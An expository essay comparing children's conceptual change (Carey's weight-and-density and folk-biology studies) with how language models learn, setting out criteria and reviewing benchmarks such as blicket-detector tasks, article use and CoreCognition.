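# Do Language Models Reorganise Their Concepts or Only Learn Surface Regularities?

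## What conceptual change means in child development

Conceptual change is learning in which a person reorganises the concepts behind a set of beliefs, whereas ordinary learning only adds beliefs. The idea comes from the history of science. Until the eighteenth century, physicists used a single concept for both how hot a thing is and how much heat it holds. Joseph Black separated temperature from heat, and the older concept makes no sense in any theory since. Developmental psychologists later argued that children go through the same kind of change when they learn about living things, matter and number.

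Researchers now ask a similar question about language models, the neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text. They ask whether a model's concepts reorganise as it gets better at answering questions about the world, or whether it only learns more regularities in wording. Both the terms of this question and most of the possible mistakes in answering it come from the research on children.

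### Adding facts and changing concepts

Most learning is enrichment, in which the learner takes in new facts that they can express with concepts they already have. A child needs no new concept to believe that crickets have ears on their legs or that octopus blood is blue. Both examples appear in *Becoming a Cognitive Scientist* (Carey, 2022), a memoir by the Harvard psychologist Susan Carey, who has spent most of her career studying conceptual change. Enrichment can even produce new categories. A child who learns to tell poodles from collies and terriers has divided dogs into smaller groups, but *Knowledge Enrichment and Conceptual Change in Folkbiology* (Johnson and Carey, 1998) counts this as enrichment because the child still uses the concept dog as before.

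Conceptual change requires giving up some part of one's existing concepts. *Science and Core Knowledge* (Carey and Spelke, 1996) illustrates several forms of it with examples from both science and childhood.

In differentiation, one concept splits into two or more, and the parent concept drops out of use. A preschool child's idea of "not alive" covers what adults separate into dead, inanimate, unreal and non-existent. Once children have the separate ideas, they stop using the blended one, whereas in the case of the dogs the parent concept stays in use.

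In coalescence, by contrast, the learner merges concepts that used to stand for fundamentally different kinds of thing. Young children see animals as beings that behave and plants as a different kind of thing. By about age ten, and perhaps as early as seven or eight, they have joined the two under the single concept "living thing".

A concept can also keep its name and most of its members while its core changes. The core is the property that explains the concept's other properties and determines what falls under it. Carey (1988) reported in *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults* that four- and five-year-olds typically do not realise that all animals have babies. Reproduction is not at the core of their concept of an animal, and they think of a baby as a small, helpless animal, whereas older children think of a baby as offspring. Both groups would pick out much the same creatures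 in a picture book, so a naming test would miss the change.

Two systems of concepts are incommensurable when each contains concepts that cannot be translated into the other. Carey's example is a four-year-old who worried about how statues can fail to be alive when we can still see them. The child's "not alive" also suggests absence, so a visible thing that is not alive seems contradictory to the child, though not to an adult. No single adult word (dead, inanimate, missing) expresses what the child means. Psychologists use the term for a local mismatch between systems that otherwise overlap. In *From core cognition to intuitive theories*, a review of Carey's main book, Heintz (2012) explains that the two parties share most of their concepts and can usually work out what the other is referring to on a given occasion. This allows an adult to learn the child's system, more or less as one learns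 a language, and then describe it.

Carey and Spelke allow for many intermediate cases between enrichment and conceptual change. In children, conceptual change takes years.

### One concept of heavy

The most closely studied example concerns weight and density. Suppose block A weighs 200 g and fills 100 cubic centimetres, while block B weighs 150 g and fills 50. A is 50 g heavier, but it weighs 2 g per cubic centimetre and B weighs 3 g, so B is denser. A piece of A the size of B would weigh only 100 g, compared with B's 150 g.

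When asked which block is heavier, an adult answers A, and when asked which block is made of the heavier kind of stuff, the adult answers B. A child with a single concept of "heavy" treats these as the same question and gives one answer to both, usually A.

That pair of answers does not settle which concepts the child has, because a child with a concept of weight but none of density would also say A twice. Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985), in *On differentiation*, set out to tell these two states apart. They reasoned that a child who lacks a concept of density should never adjust for size on any task, whereas a child whose single concept contains both "heavy" and "heavy for its size" should adjust only sometimes and unsystematically, depending on what the situation brings to mind. Only a range of tasks could distinguish the two, so they gave a battery of them to 78 children between three and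 nine.

In one task, children practised with same-sized pieces of steel and aluminium and then sorted ten wrapped blocks into a steel family and an aluminium family. The wrapping hid the metal, so they had to judge by weight and size. Weight alone was misleading for four of the blocks, because the two smallest steel blocks (72 and 148 g) were lighter than the two largest aluminium blocks (263 and 300 g). These four blocks accounted for 85% of the sorting errors. Most three- and four-year-olds sorted by how heavy a block felt. Five- to seven-year-olds most often sorted some of the four correctly by taking size into account, and others by weight alone. When the experimenters then put a small steel block in one of the child's hands and a large aluminium block in the other and asked which was steel, even the eight- and nine-year-olds got almost half the answers wrong.

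Smith and colleagues combined this with a third task, in which children could see the materials and had to say whether one of two cylinders was "made of a heavier kind of stuff". The table below shows their classification of the children across the density tasks, converted to numbers of children. The column for no sign of density includes a few children whose answers followed no pattern.

| Age | Children | No sign of density | One concept mixing weight and density | Two separate concepts |
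|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 18 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 5 | 18 | 3 | 15 | 0 |
| 6–7 | 12 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| 8–9 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

Smith and colleagues argue that the children lacked a concept of density, rather than having the concept and finding the calculation hard. They grant that comparing two blocks in the hand demands more reasoning than sorting them one at a time. But in the task with visible materials, the children had already felt that a piece of brass outweighs a piece of aluminium of the same size, so a child with a concept of density had much less to work out. Seeing the metal helped only the oldest group, not the three- to seven-year-olds.

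Better evidence for a single blended concept comes from mistakes in the opposite direction. In some pairs of cylinders, as with blocks A and B, the larger one was heavier and the smaller one was denser. Asked which was heavier, children got these pairs wrong 23% of the time, and from age four up, children named the lighter cylinder only on these pairs. Eleven children showed this pattern. Eight of them had also mixed the two senses of "heavy" on the density tasks, and seven of those eight had done a density task earlier in the same session, which had presumably put "heavy for its size" in their minds. Neither difficulty telling weights apart nor the lack of a density concept can easily explain this, though eleven children is a small sample.

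The battery also included two tasks that served roughly as a control. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget and his collaborator Bärbel Inhelder had claimed that young children fuse weight with size. Smith and colleagues asked the same children which cubes would fit into a box and which would collapse a foam-rubber bridge. On the box task, the children made 11 errors in 624 answers. They made more errors on the bridge task, but no more for big light cubes and small heavy ones (10%) than for cubes whose size and weight agreed (14%). The children could therefore tell size from weight and follow this kind of task, so their difficulty was specific to density.

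As the concept split, its core also changed. Three quarters of the four- to six-year-olds said that a piece of Styrofoam weighs nothing, because it does not feel as if it weighs anything. Three quarters of the eight- and nine-year-olds said it weighs a tiny bit, since everything has to weigh something. The older children treated weight as a property of matter rather than as what a hand feels. The two changes support each other, because a child who thinks that even the smallest crumb of clay is still clay and has weight has a reason to treat heaviness for size as a property of the material. Later data suggest that the shift is still incomplete at that age. TERC, an education research organisation, asked American third graders about a piece of clay too small to see, and only 7% of the younger ones said that it would both take up space and weigh something.

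Smith and colleagues saw each child at only one age, so they inferred the sequence from no concept of density, through a blend, to two concepts by comparing age groups. The sample was small and came partly from a private school in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Half of the three-year-olds already showed the mixed pattern, so the first step is less clear-cut than their summary suggests. The evidence for the step from one concept to two is stronger, since no child under six had made it and two thirds of the oldest group had.

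### Piaget, Spelke and Carey

Piaget explained such changes by a sequence of stages in the operations a mind can carry out. On his account, a child's thinking is at first preoperational, then reaches concrete operations at around seven or eight and formal operations in adolescence. The stages are general, so for him a child who lacks the operations lacks them in every subject. On this view, young children do not yet have true concepts. They start with a single vague notion of quantity, which slowly separates into size, weight and volume. Piaget used the stages to explain his best-known results, including those from conservation tasks, in which a child judges that there is more juice after someone pours it into a taller glass.

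Carey read Piaget and Inhelder's book on quantity as a graduate student and noticed that every chapter gave two explanations of its results, one based on the child's theory of matter and one based on the stages of logic. She concluded that the theory of matter was enough. She points out that nobody thinks Lavoisier replaced Priestley's chemistry because he had better logic, or that either man could reason better than Newton, who lived long before them. The weight and density results fit her reading better than Piaget's. The blended concept has distinct parts, which children can use separately when a task prompts them, so it is hardly a diffuse whole. The youngest children also seem to start with plain weight and form the blend later.

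Carey has since partly revised her position. In training studies that she describes in the memoir, children learned the elements of a biology built around the idea of life, and their progress depended on how well they could inhibit a response and switch between rules. These are general abilities that grow throughout childhood, and she writes that Piaget was right on this point. The same children also learned fun facts about animals, but vocabulary size predicted their success with those.

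Elizabeth Spelke, Carey's colleague at Harvard, argues in *Précis of What Babies Know* (2024) that infants have six systems of core knowledge, which deal with places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. These systems are working when an infant first meets the things they apply to, they run automatically and without awareness, and other animals share them. Core knowledge resembles a theory in that it supports inferences about what nobody can see, such as where a hidden object has gone, but unlike a theory it is permanent. Carey and Spelke agreed in 1996 that children elaborate core knowledge but never revise it, and that it persists in adults who have learned a physics that contradicts it.

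Their disagreement is over everything that comes later. When the two met in the early 1980s, by Carey's account, Spelke thought that conceptual change was extremely rare and happened only when scientists deliberately built theories. Carey thought that what is extremely rare is for a concept to stay the same throughout life. The distance has shrunk, since Spelke put her name in 1996 to a list of childhood cases that includes biology, matter and number. Carey still gives restructuring the larger part. Nothing in core knowledge, on her view, supplies the concepts alive or density, and children have to build them, partly by bootstrapping, in which they learn words first as placeholders and give them meaning afterwards. (The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that nobody can learn a truly new concept in this way or any other.)

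Some psychologists go further than Spelke and hold that children's knowledge of living things grows only by enrichment. Johnson and Carey tested this view with ten people who had Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that lowers general intelligence but leaves vocabulary relatively strong. If enrichment is the only kind of learning, a person's general knowledge about animals and grasp of the central biological concepts should rise together. The ten performed like a comparison group with a mental age of nearly eleven on facts about animals, but like six-year-olds on questions that required understanding life, death or what makes an animal the kind it is. One of them, a 21-year-old woman, had read several vampire novels. When asked why vampires bite people, she thought for a long time and said they must have "an inordinate fondness for necks". She knew facts from the stories but lacked the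 idea of a being between life and death, which connects those facts.

The two sets of questions were similarly demanding apart from their content, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap well. Carey concedes that the study doesn't establish which impairment was responsible. It does show that a person can say a great deal about a subject, correctly and fluently, with the concepts of a much younger child. Anyone who tests a language model has to consider whether the same is true of the model.

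Carey and Spelke had both placed core knowledge between perception and thought, but Carey (2024), in *The role of language in transcending core knowledge*, now places it on the side of perception. She argues that the usual reasons for the middle position, that core knowledge is abstract and combines the senses, also apply to perception. Vision can represent something as abstract as one thing causing another to move, and the perception of space that guides reaching combines the senses.

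In her view, format is what separates perception from thought. Perception is iconic, meaning that its representations mirror the relations among the things they stand for, as a map or picture does. Thought is propositional, with separate symbols that combine as words do in a sentence. Iconic representations have no symbols for "not", "all" or "same". For example, a picture of a table with no dog on it has no part that means "no dog".

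Carey cites as support experiments in which infants listen to strings of identical syllables. They notice an odd syllable in strings of up to four, but not in strings of five or six. Length should not matter to an infant who had grasped a rule such as "all the syllables are the same". Carey only speculates that every core system is iconic. If that is right, core knowledge is a form of perception and differs more from adult concepts than Spelke's picture implies, and language would have to account for much of the difference.

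Spelke (2024), in *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, is not persuaded that all core knowledge is iconic. When rats meet an unexpected barrier in a familiar place, they pause, and brain cells that represent particular places fire in sequences matching the different routes to the goal before the rat chooses one. Each sequence has discrete parts, one for each place along the way, and represents a journey the rat may never make. She concludes that the core system for places is only partly iconic. This is a good counterexample, though it concerns only one of the six core systems.

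Bai and colleagues are among those who have since taken up the perceptual view. In reply, *"Core perception" cannot ignore issues of conceptual content and functional role* objects that signs of perceptual processing do not settle what a representation is about or how the rest of the mind uses it. That seems right, and it applies well beyond infants. A system may follow an object behind a screen without being able to use the idea of an object in any other reasoning.

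### How a language model learns

A language model starts as a network of numerical settings with random values. Training software feeds it text in small pieces, each a word or part of a word, and at every point the network gives a probability to each possible next piece. The software then adjusts the settings slightly to raise the probability of the piece that actually follows. It repeats this over a body of text that often contains trillions of pieces. Developers then usually train the model further on examples of good answers, ratings of its replies and problems with checkable solutions, so that it follows instructions and reasons in steps. Unlike a child, the model never handles physical objects during this training.

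Most of that text was written by people, mostly adults who had already been through the changes described above. Some now comes from other models, which learned from the same kind of writing. Physics textbooks consistently distinguish weight from density. A model that answers "A is heavier, B is denser" may therefore have learned the distinction from that text, without ever having had a single concept that combined the two.

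Children differ from language models in degree, since they also grow up surrounded by adult talk. Lupyan and colleagues (2026), in *How important is language for human like intelligence*, complain that accounts of human knowledge have paid surprisingly little attention to it. But a child can also feel how heavy things are, and for years this experience competes with what adults say. A text-only model has no such competing source. It does learn from ordinary English, which uses "heavy" both for the weight of a suitcase and for the density of lead. Partway through training, a model might well treat the two senses as one for a time, and its answers at the end of training would not show whether it had.

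## What would show that a learner has reorganised its concepts

Johnson and Carey's Williams syndrome study used two sets of questions about living things to separate factual knowledge from conceptual understanding. The first set tested knowledge that children can already express with the concepts they have in preschool, such as the names of animals and which of them breathe. The second set required the concepts of life, death and species that children usually develop between about six and twelve.

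The ten people with Williams syndrome were 24 years old on average and had the vocabulary of a typical eleven-year-old. Johnson and Carey paired each of them with a normally developing child who had a vocabulary of about the same size. These children were nearly ten on average. A third group had nine children aged about six and a half.

Where they could, the researchers used the same kind of task in both batteries and changed only the content. In the first battery, they told participants that people have an omentum inside them and asked which other things have one. A participant can answer by judging how similar each thing is to a person. In the second, they said that dogs have a golgi inside them and asked whether people do too. To say yes, a participant has to regard people as one animal among many, which preschool children rarely do.

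| Battery | Measure | Williams syndrome | Older children | Six-year-olds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Animals named | 14.4 | 14.8 | 8.0 |
| Facts | Bodily properties correctly given to animals | 95% | 97% | 80% |
| Concepts | Lifeless things correctly judged not alive | 53% | 86% | 83% |
| Concepts | Participants who said people have what dogs have | 20% | 70% | 11% |
| Concepts | Understanding of death (−1 to 2) | −0.7 | 1.1 | −0.3 |
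| Concepts | Adult-level results over the whole battery | 15% | 55% | 23% |

The scale for death runs from −1, for the idea that a dead person has gone away or is asleep, to 2, for the idea that the body has stopped working. The people with Williams syndrome scored low on it, although they had plenty to say about death. Half of them mentioned that bodies decay, compared with 40% of the older children, and they were also more likely than those children to talk about heaven. A man of 32 spoke at length about burial, cremation and the wishes of the family, and called death "a different part of life", but he never mentioned anything that happens in a body when it dies.

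The people with Williams syndrome are evidence against the idea that learning enough facts about animals gives someone a concept of life. The results from the normally developing children could have suggested this idea on their own, because scores on the two batteries rose together even after the researchers controlled for age. However, the first battery had no questions about plants, so the people with Williams syndrome may have lacked some of the facts from which other children build the concept.

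### Seven kinds of evidence

Even in the second battery, a single task could mislead. One woman with Williams syndrome judged all the animals and plants to be alive and nothing else, as an adult would. But 62% of her reasons were the kind preschool children give, such as that a thing exists or is useful, compared with 9% for the older children who made the same judgements. She also explained death without mentioning how the body works. Johnson and Carey concluded that she had almost certainly learned, as an isolated fact, that people call plants and animals "alive".

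Seven criteria, drawn from this study and the work on density, apply equally to a child, an adult and a neural network. Each rules out some ways that a learner could answer correctly without reorganising its concepts, but not others.

| Criterion | What it excludes | What it cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Success on matched controls | A fixed habit, such as always naming the larger object | A more elaborate habit that happens to fit both items |
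| Transfer to new tasks and wordings | Memorised answers, or a rule tied to one phrasing | Earlier training on the supposedly new tasks |
| Errors that fit an earlier theory | Guessing and scattered gaps in knowledge | A simple shortcut that produces the same errors, or errors copied from people |
| Related concepts changing together | An isolated fact learned by heart | A general improvement that raises every score at once |
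| Precursors appearing first | A finished concept acquired in one step | Easy or common material that the learner simply picks up sooner |
| Learning new cases from few examples | Case-by-case memorisation | A concept that the learner had all along |
| An internal representation that causes the answers | Information that sits in the network unused | A representation that was never any different, or one that works only for a narrow set of questions |

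A matched control for a density question is a second pair of blocks that looks much the same but has the opposite answer. If the larger block is denser in one pair and the smaller block is denser in the other, a learner who always chooses by size will get one pair wrong.

Learning from few examples is a different test, which measures how fast someone learns and how they generalise. A learner who has the concept of density can learn a made-up word for "denser" from two or three pairs of objects and then apply it to new materials. Without the concept, the learner has to memorise each pair or will generalise by weight. The same reasoning underlies the inductive bias test, which researchers have used on networks that predict orbits.

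Researchers look for an internal representation with a probe, a simple predictor that reads a quantity from a network's activity. But Millière and Rathkopf (2024) point out in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that researchers can decode a feature from a large network even when it contributes little to what the network does. So the evidence must also include an intervention, in which researchers change the activity that the probe reads and check whether the answers change as they would if the network used the concept.

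Matched controls, transfer and quick learning are evidence that a learner has a concept. To find evidence that the concept has replaced an earlier one, researchers have to examine the old errors, the precursors and whether related ideas shifted too, and they have to do this at more than one point in time.

### Two learners with the same score

Suppose two learners each answer ten questions about which of two objects is made of the denser material. The heavier object is denser in six of the pairs and less dense in the other four. Both learners get six right. The first misses the four pairs in which the heavier object is less dense, while the second misses four at random.

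The two learners have the same score but make different errors. There are 210 ways to choose four questions out of ten, so a learner whose four errors fell at random would miss the same four as the first learner only once in 210 times. The first learner is almost certainly answering by weight. It would score 100% on ten pairs in which the heavier object is denser, and zero on ten pairs of the other kind. The second learner would get about six out of ten on any mixture. The first learner's total therefore depends largely on the mixture the experimenter chose.

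The first learner's errors could come from a concept of weight alone or from a blend of weight and density, as the children's could, but also from misreading "denser" as "heavier". Asking which object is heavier would help here too, since density should interfere with the answer only if the learner has a blend. The second learner may be guessing, or may understand density but often make mistakes. Asking the same questions in other words would help, since such mistakes should fall on different questions each time.

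Real learners' errors rarely fit a pattern this neatly. If the first learner had missed three of the four conflicting pairs and one of the others, four errors placed at random would include at least three conflicting pairs in 25 of the 210 cases, or about 12%. Psychologists faced this problem with the balance scale, a task in which children see weights hanging at different distances from the middle of a beam and predict which side will go down. Robert Siegler assigned each child to a rule, such as "the side with more weights goes down", by the pattern of right and wrong answers. *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis* (1997) argues that the cut-off for assigning a child to a rule is arbitrary. It proposes latent class analysis instead, a statistical method that estimates from all the children's answers how many rules are needed to explain them and what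 those rules are.

That method needs many learners, and one of its two data sets came from 484 schoolchildren. A language model is a single learner, however often researchers question it. They can partly make up for this by writing many more conflicting items, since a model can answer far more of them than a four-year-old could before getting tired.

### Three explanations of a good result

A language model's success on questions about density has three broad explanations. The model may rely on surface regularities, such as "lead" and "denser" often occurring together in text. It may have acquired separate concepts of weight and density from the adults who wrote its training text. Or it may have treated weight and density as one concept at first, then reorganised its concepts during training to separate them.

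A model that has learned only surface regularities should fail on matched controls and on materials that people seldom write about. A model with adult concepts should pass these tests, even if it never had anything like the child's blended concept. If the model reorganised its concepts, an earlier version should also have systematically made the errors that a blended concept produces, and ideas connected with density should change at about the time those errors disappear.

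The second explanation doesn't require a model to have handled anything. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that language already carries stable traces of people's dealings with things, and asks whether a model can turn these traces into numerical structure. Its example is the word "Paris", which may mean a capital city, a cultural centre or a town in Texas, depending on the context. A model that has inherited these patterns of use can draw on them when it writes. Such a model would have organised knowledge, all of it derived from human language. The proposal is plausible for density as well.

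More than one explanation may hold for the same model. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews studies of models' inner workings and concludes that general mechanisms coexist with shallow heuristics. A model may therefore use a real distinction between weight and density to answer one wording of a question, but only a word association to answer another.

A single test of a finished model, however good, cannot distinguish inherited concepts from reorganised ones, because detecting change requires comparing an earlier state with a later one. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes the related but broader point that systems with very different internal organisation can produce the same outputs. Looking inside a finished model would help explain how it answers now, but would not by itself show how it came to answer that way.

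Researchers therefore need to measure the same learner at least twice. They can test checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, or test a model before and after retraining it. This is an advantage over much of the work on children, which compares different children at different ages. If a model's score rises from 60% to 100%, researchers need to look at which questions it got wrong at 60%. The rise alone is not enough evidence, because the model may have filled in gaps one by one, and even a sudden jump has other possible causes.

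A half-trained model might reproduce a childlike error from its training text, which includes the history of physics, popular misconceptions and accounts of what children say. Errors are stronger evidence when they appear in situations that no writer is likely to have described.

### Imitation and discovery

Some psychologists think that reorganisation is the wrong thing to expect of language models. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, argue that these models are cultural technologies, like the printing press, rather than intelligent agents. On this view, a model gathers and passes on what people have found out, so at best it gets good concepts from them, while children can discover things that nobody has told them.

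Their case rests partly on tests in which imitation should help little. The best known is the blicket detector, a machine that lights up or plays music when someone puts certain objects, called blickets, on it. A learner has to work out which objects are blickets and what rule governs the machine. The experimenter makes up the arrangement, so no book contains the answer. Children do well at this. Alderete, Benthall and colleagues review the results for machines in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026). They report that in 2022 Kosoy and others found that the language models GPT-3 and PaLM could not work out the causes from observations alone.

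Newer models have largely surpassed that result. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) let adults and models choose their own tests on a machine with four objects. In some cases the machine needed all of the active objects at once, and in others any one of them would do. There were 32 hypotheses, one for each possible set of objects under each rule. OpenAI's gpt-5 identified both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 "all needed" cases and in all 24 "any will do" cases. Among adults, 34 of 51 succeeded when all were needed and 48 of 51 when any would do.

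Other models did much worse when the machine needed all the objects. Gpt-5-mini solved 15 of those 24 cases and deepseek-chat only one. The 24 cases were six arrangements run four times each, so the effective sample is smaller than 24. Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models generally stay below the top human performers, whom they define as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. Gpt-5 clearly outperformed the average adult on the harder rule, and in the cases it solved, it used about as many tests as successful adults did.

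This is good evidence against the claim that models can only repeat what people have already discovered, but it is less relevant to conceptual change. Every adult has the ideas "all of them" and "any of them", any large body of text contains both, and the experimenters spelled out both rules before asking which one applied. Finding the right rule is enrichment, because the learner uses old concepts to state a new fact.

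Alderete and colleagues made the task harder by changing the rule partway through, so that a learner had to consider a kind of explanation it had not been using. They compared Anthropic's model Sonnet 4.5 alone with versions that had extra software. One addition was a map of reasoning steps for the model to follow, and the other was a set of monitors that added steps to the map when they detected signs of trouble. Over 1,085 trials, the map accounted for 94% of the gain in accuracy, and the monitors helped mainly by stopping the model from settling on the outdated rule.

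They describe the result as restructuring the space of hypotheses. But the developers wrote the monitors in advance, including one that alerts the model that the rule appears to have changed. The new idea came from these developers, several of whom work for Amigo AI, the company behind the system. A stronger test would require the model to form the idea without being told.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give a different, philosophical reply to the cultural technology view. They first defend the view against the objection that models write new sentences, arguing that a new sentence can still borrow all its meaning from the people whose words went into it. They find it harder to reconcile the view with the fact that models sometimes invent a name for something new and use the name to refer to it. These cases would be easy to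 explain if models had beliefs, desires and intentions of a limited kind.

The argument bears on whether a model means anything by its words. It doesn't establish conceptual change, because someone who invents a town and names it still uses the ordinary concept of a town. Even if Yiu and colleagues were entirely wrong about innovation, it would still be an open question whether any model has reorganised a concept.

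### Form and use of "a" and "the"

A learner can also meet one criterion without meeting another that seems related. Vázquez Martínez and Yang (2026) give an example in *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models*, which compares how 45 models and English-speaking children aged two to three use "a" and "the". The researchers used recordings of twelve children talking with their mothers. At each point where a child had said "a" or "the" before a noun, they measured how likely each model was to choose each word, given the conversation so far.

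Their first test concerns form. A child who says "the bathroom" and "a bath" may have memorised the two phrases, or may know that "the" and "a" both go with any singular noun. The usual measure is overlap, the share of nouns that a speaker uses with both words. A small sample should produce low overlap even if the speaker combines the words freely. Some psychologists took the low overlap in young children's speech as a sign of memorising. With most nouns, speakers prefer one of the two words and choose it about 82% of the time. If a child who combines the words freely says such a noun twice, the chance that the child uses both words is 1 − 0.82² − 0.18², or about 30%. Across all their nouns, the children's overlap was 25%, close to the 24% predicted for free combination.

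The second test is how children use "a" and "the" in conversation. When a mother says she will make a gate, and the child then mentions a gate, the child has to choose between "a gate" and "the gate". Both are grammatical, but usually only one suits the conversation. Adults talking to one another use a different article from the previous speaker in 21.5% of such exchanges, and the children did so in 22.6%.

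Thirty of the models passed the test of form, although Vázquez Martínez and Yang discount four that always chose the same word. Only two models passed both tests. One was trained on 100 million words and the other on 30 billion, whereas a child of this age has heard perhaps 10 to 20 million. Two models trained on 10 million words passed the test of form but changed the word about 43% of the time, twice as often as people do.

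The count of two depends on small differences. A model passed if its results did not differ significantly from the benchmark across the twelve children, and one that changed the word 23.9% of the time passed while another at 24.7% failed. The second model had matched the child's own choice in 90% of cases, so its failure is weak evidence against it. The test also compares only overall rates, so a model could pass by changing the word as often as people do, even in the wrong places. The recordings were probably in the training data of many of the models, and none had a billion or more parameters (the adjustable settings of a network), so we can conclude little about current large models from these results.

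The doubled rate in the small models is much harder to dismiss. These models had learned which combinations English allows before learning when to use them, whereas the children had already learned both. Neither result shows a change of concept, but a researcher who measured only form would have found no difference between these models and the children.

### Whether human tests are fair to models

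A learner may also be able to define a concept without being able to apply it. Teachers usually take a good definition as a sign of understanding, and *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tries to specify when this is justified. The paper calls a set of questions a "keystone" if no human misunderstanding of the concept would produce correct answers to all of them. Exams work because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and a good exam detects all of them. If models misunderstand it in other ways, they can pass the exam and still lack the concept.

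To see whether this happens, they asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. About 94% of the definitions were correct. Models that had defined a concept correctly still failed about 40% of the tasks that involved producing or editing an example of it. When asked to recognise examples, the models were wrong a little over a quarter of the time. The published failure rate for this task is 55% because it uses a scale on which guessing scores 100%.

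These figures describe old models, but the lesson about test design doesn't depend on them. The contrast with people seems overstated. The woman who sorted living from nonliving things perfectly, but gave a preschooler's reasons, had passed what looks like a keystone question without having the concept behind it. Tests designed for people can fail on people too, so there is reason to ask for several kinds of evidence from every learner.

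Tests can also miss a concept that a learner has. Psychologists separate competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what a learner does on a given occasion. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a nervous student who knows the material may do badly. Millière and Rathkopf complain that language model researchers use the distinction almost only to explain away models' successes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two opposite errors. Anthropomorphism is reading human traits into a model too readily. Anthropodenial, a term from the primatologist Frans de Waal, is refusing to recognise a capacity because it looks different from ours.

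Many failures come from demands that have nothing to do with the concept being tested. Hu and Frank, whose work Millière and Rathkopf discuss, tested models on grammar by asking which of two sentences was better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often produced better results, because it didn't require a model to make a judgement about language and report it as a number.

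Unequal conditions can also distort a comparison. Lakretz and others had found that people did better than models on sentences with several clauses nested inside one another. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none of these. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

Other cases are harder to judge. Models that could solve analogies between strings of letters did worse when researchers scrambled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell took this as a sign that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which the models did badly. They may be right, but anyone reasoning by analogy in an unfamiliar order has to keep track of positions somehow, and it is unclear whether doing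 so is part of the ability or an obstacle to showing it. The claim that a model has a hidden ability is weak unless the model succeeds once someone removes the obstacle.

The standard of success must also be fair. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against expecting near-perfect accuracy from models while overlooking people's mistakes. The older children in the Williams syndrome study reached the adult level on only 55% of the measures in the second battery, yet nobody concluded that they had no understanding of biology. A model also doesn't have to work as people do. Millière and Rathkopf compare a network that has memorised a table of sums with one that has learned a general method of addition unlike ours. Only the second can add, even though its method is unfamiliar. By the same reasoning, a model that reorganises its concepts could start from a theory that no child has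 held, but its early errors would have to fit some coherent theory.

The gap between competence and performance causes the most trouble when researchers compare checkpoints. Early in training, a model may be unable to follow a question or answer with a single letter. If a later checkpoint passes a density test that an earlier one failed, its concept of density may have changed, or it may only have learned how to take tests. Smith and colleagues faced a similar problem with small children, so they also gave them tasks about size, which made similar demands but didn't involve density. A checkpoint that passes the size questions but fails the density ones can at least follow the task.

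## Core knowledge of objects and the order in which abilities appear

Infants cannot say what they expect an object to do, so psychologists measure how long they look at different scenes. In a typical test, an infant sees two scenes that match except that something impossible happens in one. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and reappears in the first scene, but never comes out in the second. If infants look longer at the second scene, psychologists infer that they expected the ball to go on existing while it was out of sight. This expectation is called object permanence.

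An infant might also look longer at a scene just because it is prettier or newer, so experimenters usually begin with ordinary scenes to get the infant used to the display. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) note in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* that this reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

A looking-time test can show that a learner has a concept of an object, but not that the concept has changed, and Carey and Spelke hold that this core concept never changes. This early knowledge still matters to the question of conceptual change because children seem to build later concepts on it. A child who thought that things vanished when hidden could hardly learn how the parts of a closed machine push one another. Similarly, a child often has to work out what a person can see in order to tell what that person wants. If language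 models appear to have the later abilities without the earlier ones, either they acquired them in a different way or they lack the full ability.

### Twelve abilities in 230 models

In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) looked for this order in vision language models. Their benchmark, CoreCognition, has 1,503 questions about images and videos and covers twelve abilities, which they assigned to Piaget's stages, from the sensorimotor stage of infancy to the formal operations of adolescence. In their 2025 revision, they report results for 230 models, each tested with eleven prompts.

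The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly by people and by three models: GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, and QVQ-72B from the Chinese developer Qwen.

| Stage | Ability | People | GPT-4o | o1 | QVQ-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor | Seeing where one object ends and another begins | 86 | 87 | 79 | 83 |
| Sensorimotor | Continuity of a partly hidden object | 79 | 63 | 64 | 65 |
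| Sensorimotor | Object permanence | 88 | 53 | 57 | 53 |
| Sensorimotor | Spatial relations | 76 | 68 | 61 | 70 |
| Sensorimotor | Constant size, shape and colour | 91 | 81 | 88 | 80 |
| Concrete operations | Intuitive physics | 92 | 59 | 75 | 59 |
| Concrete operations | Taking another's visual perspective | 92 | 43 | 55 | 83 |
| Concrete operations | Conservation | 89 | 70 | 78 | 81 |
| Concrete operations | Categories within categories | 72 | 58 | 75 | 45 |
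| Formal operations | Understanding intentions | 82 | 85 | 88 | 31 |
| Formal operations | Mechanical reasoning | 88 | 78 | 85 | 50 |
| Formal operations | Tool use | 92 | 97 | 98 | 95 |

o1 averages 90% on the three abilities that appear latest, slightly above people's 87%, but only 70% on the five that appear earliest, compared with 84% for people. Li and colleagues found the same contrast across the models as a whole when they adjusted for guessing.

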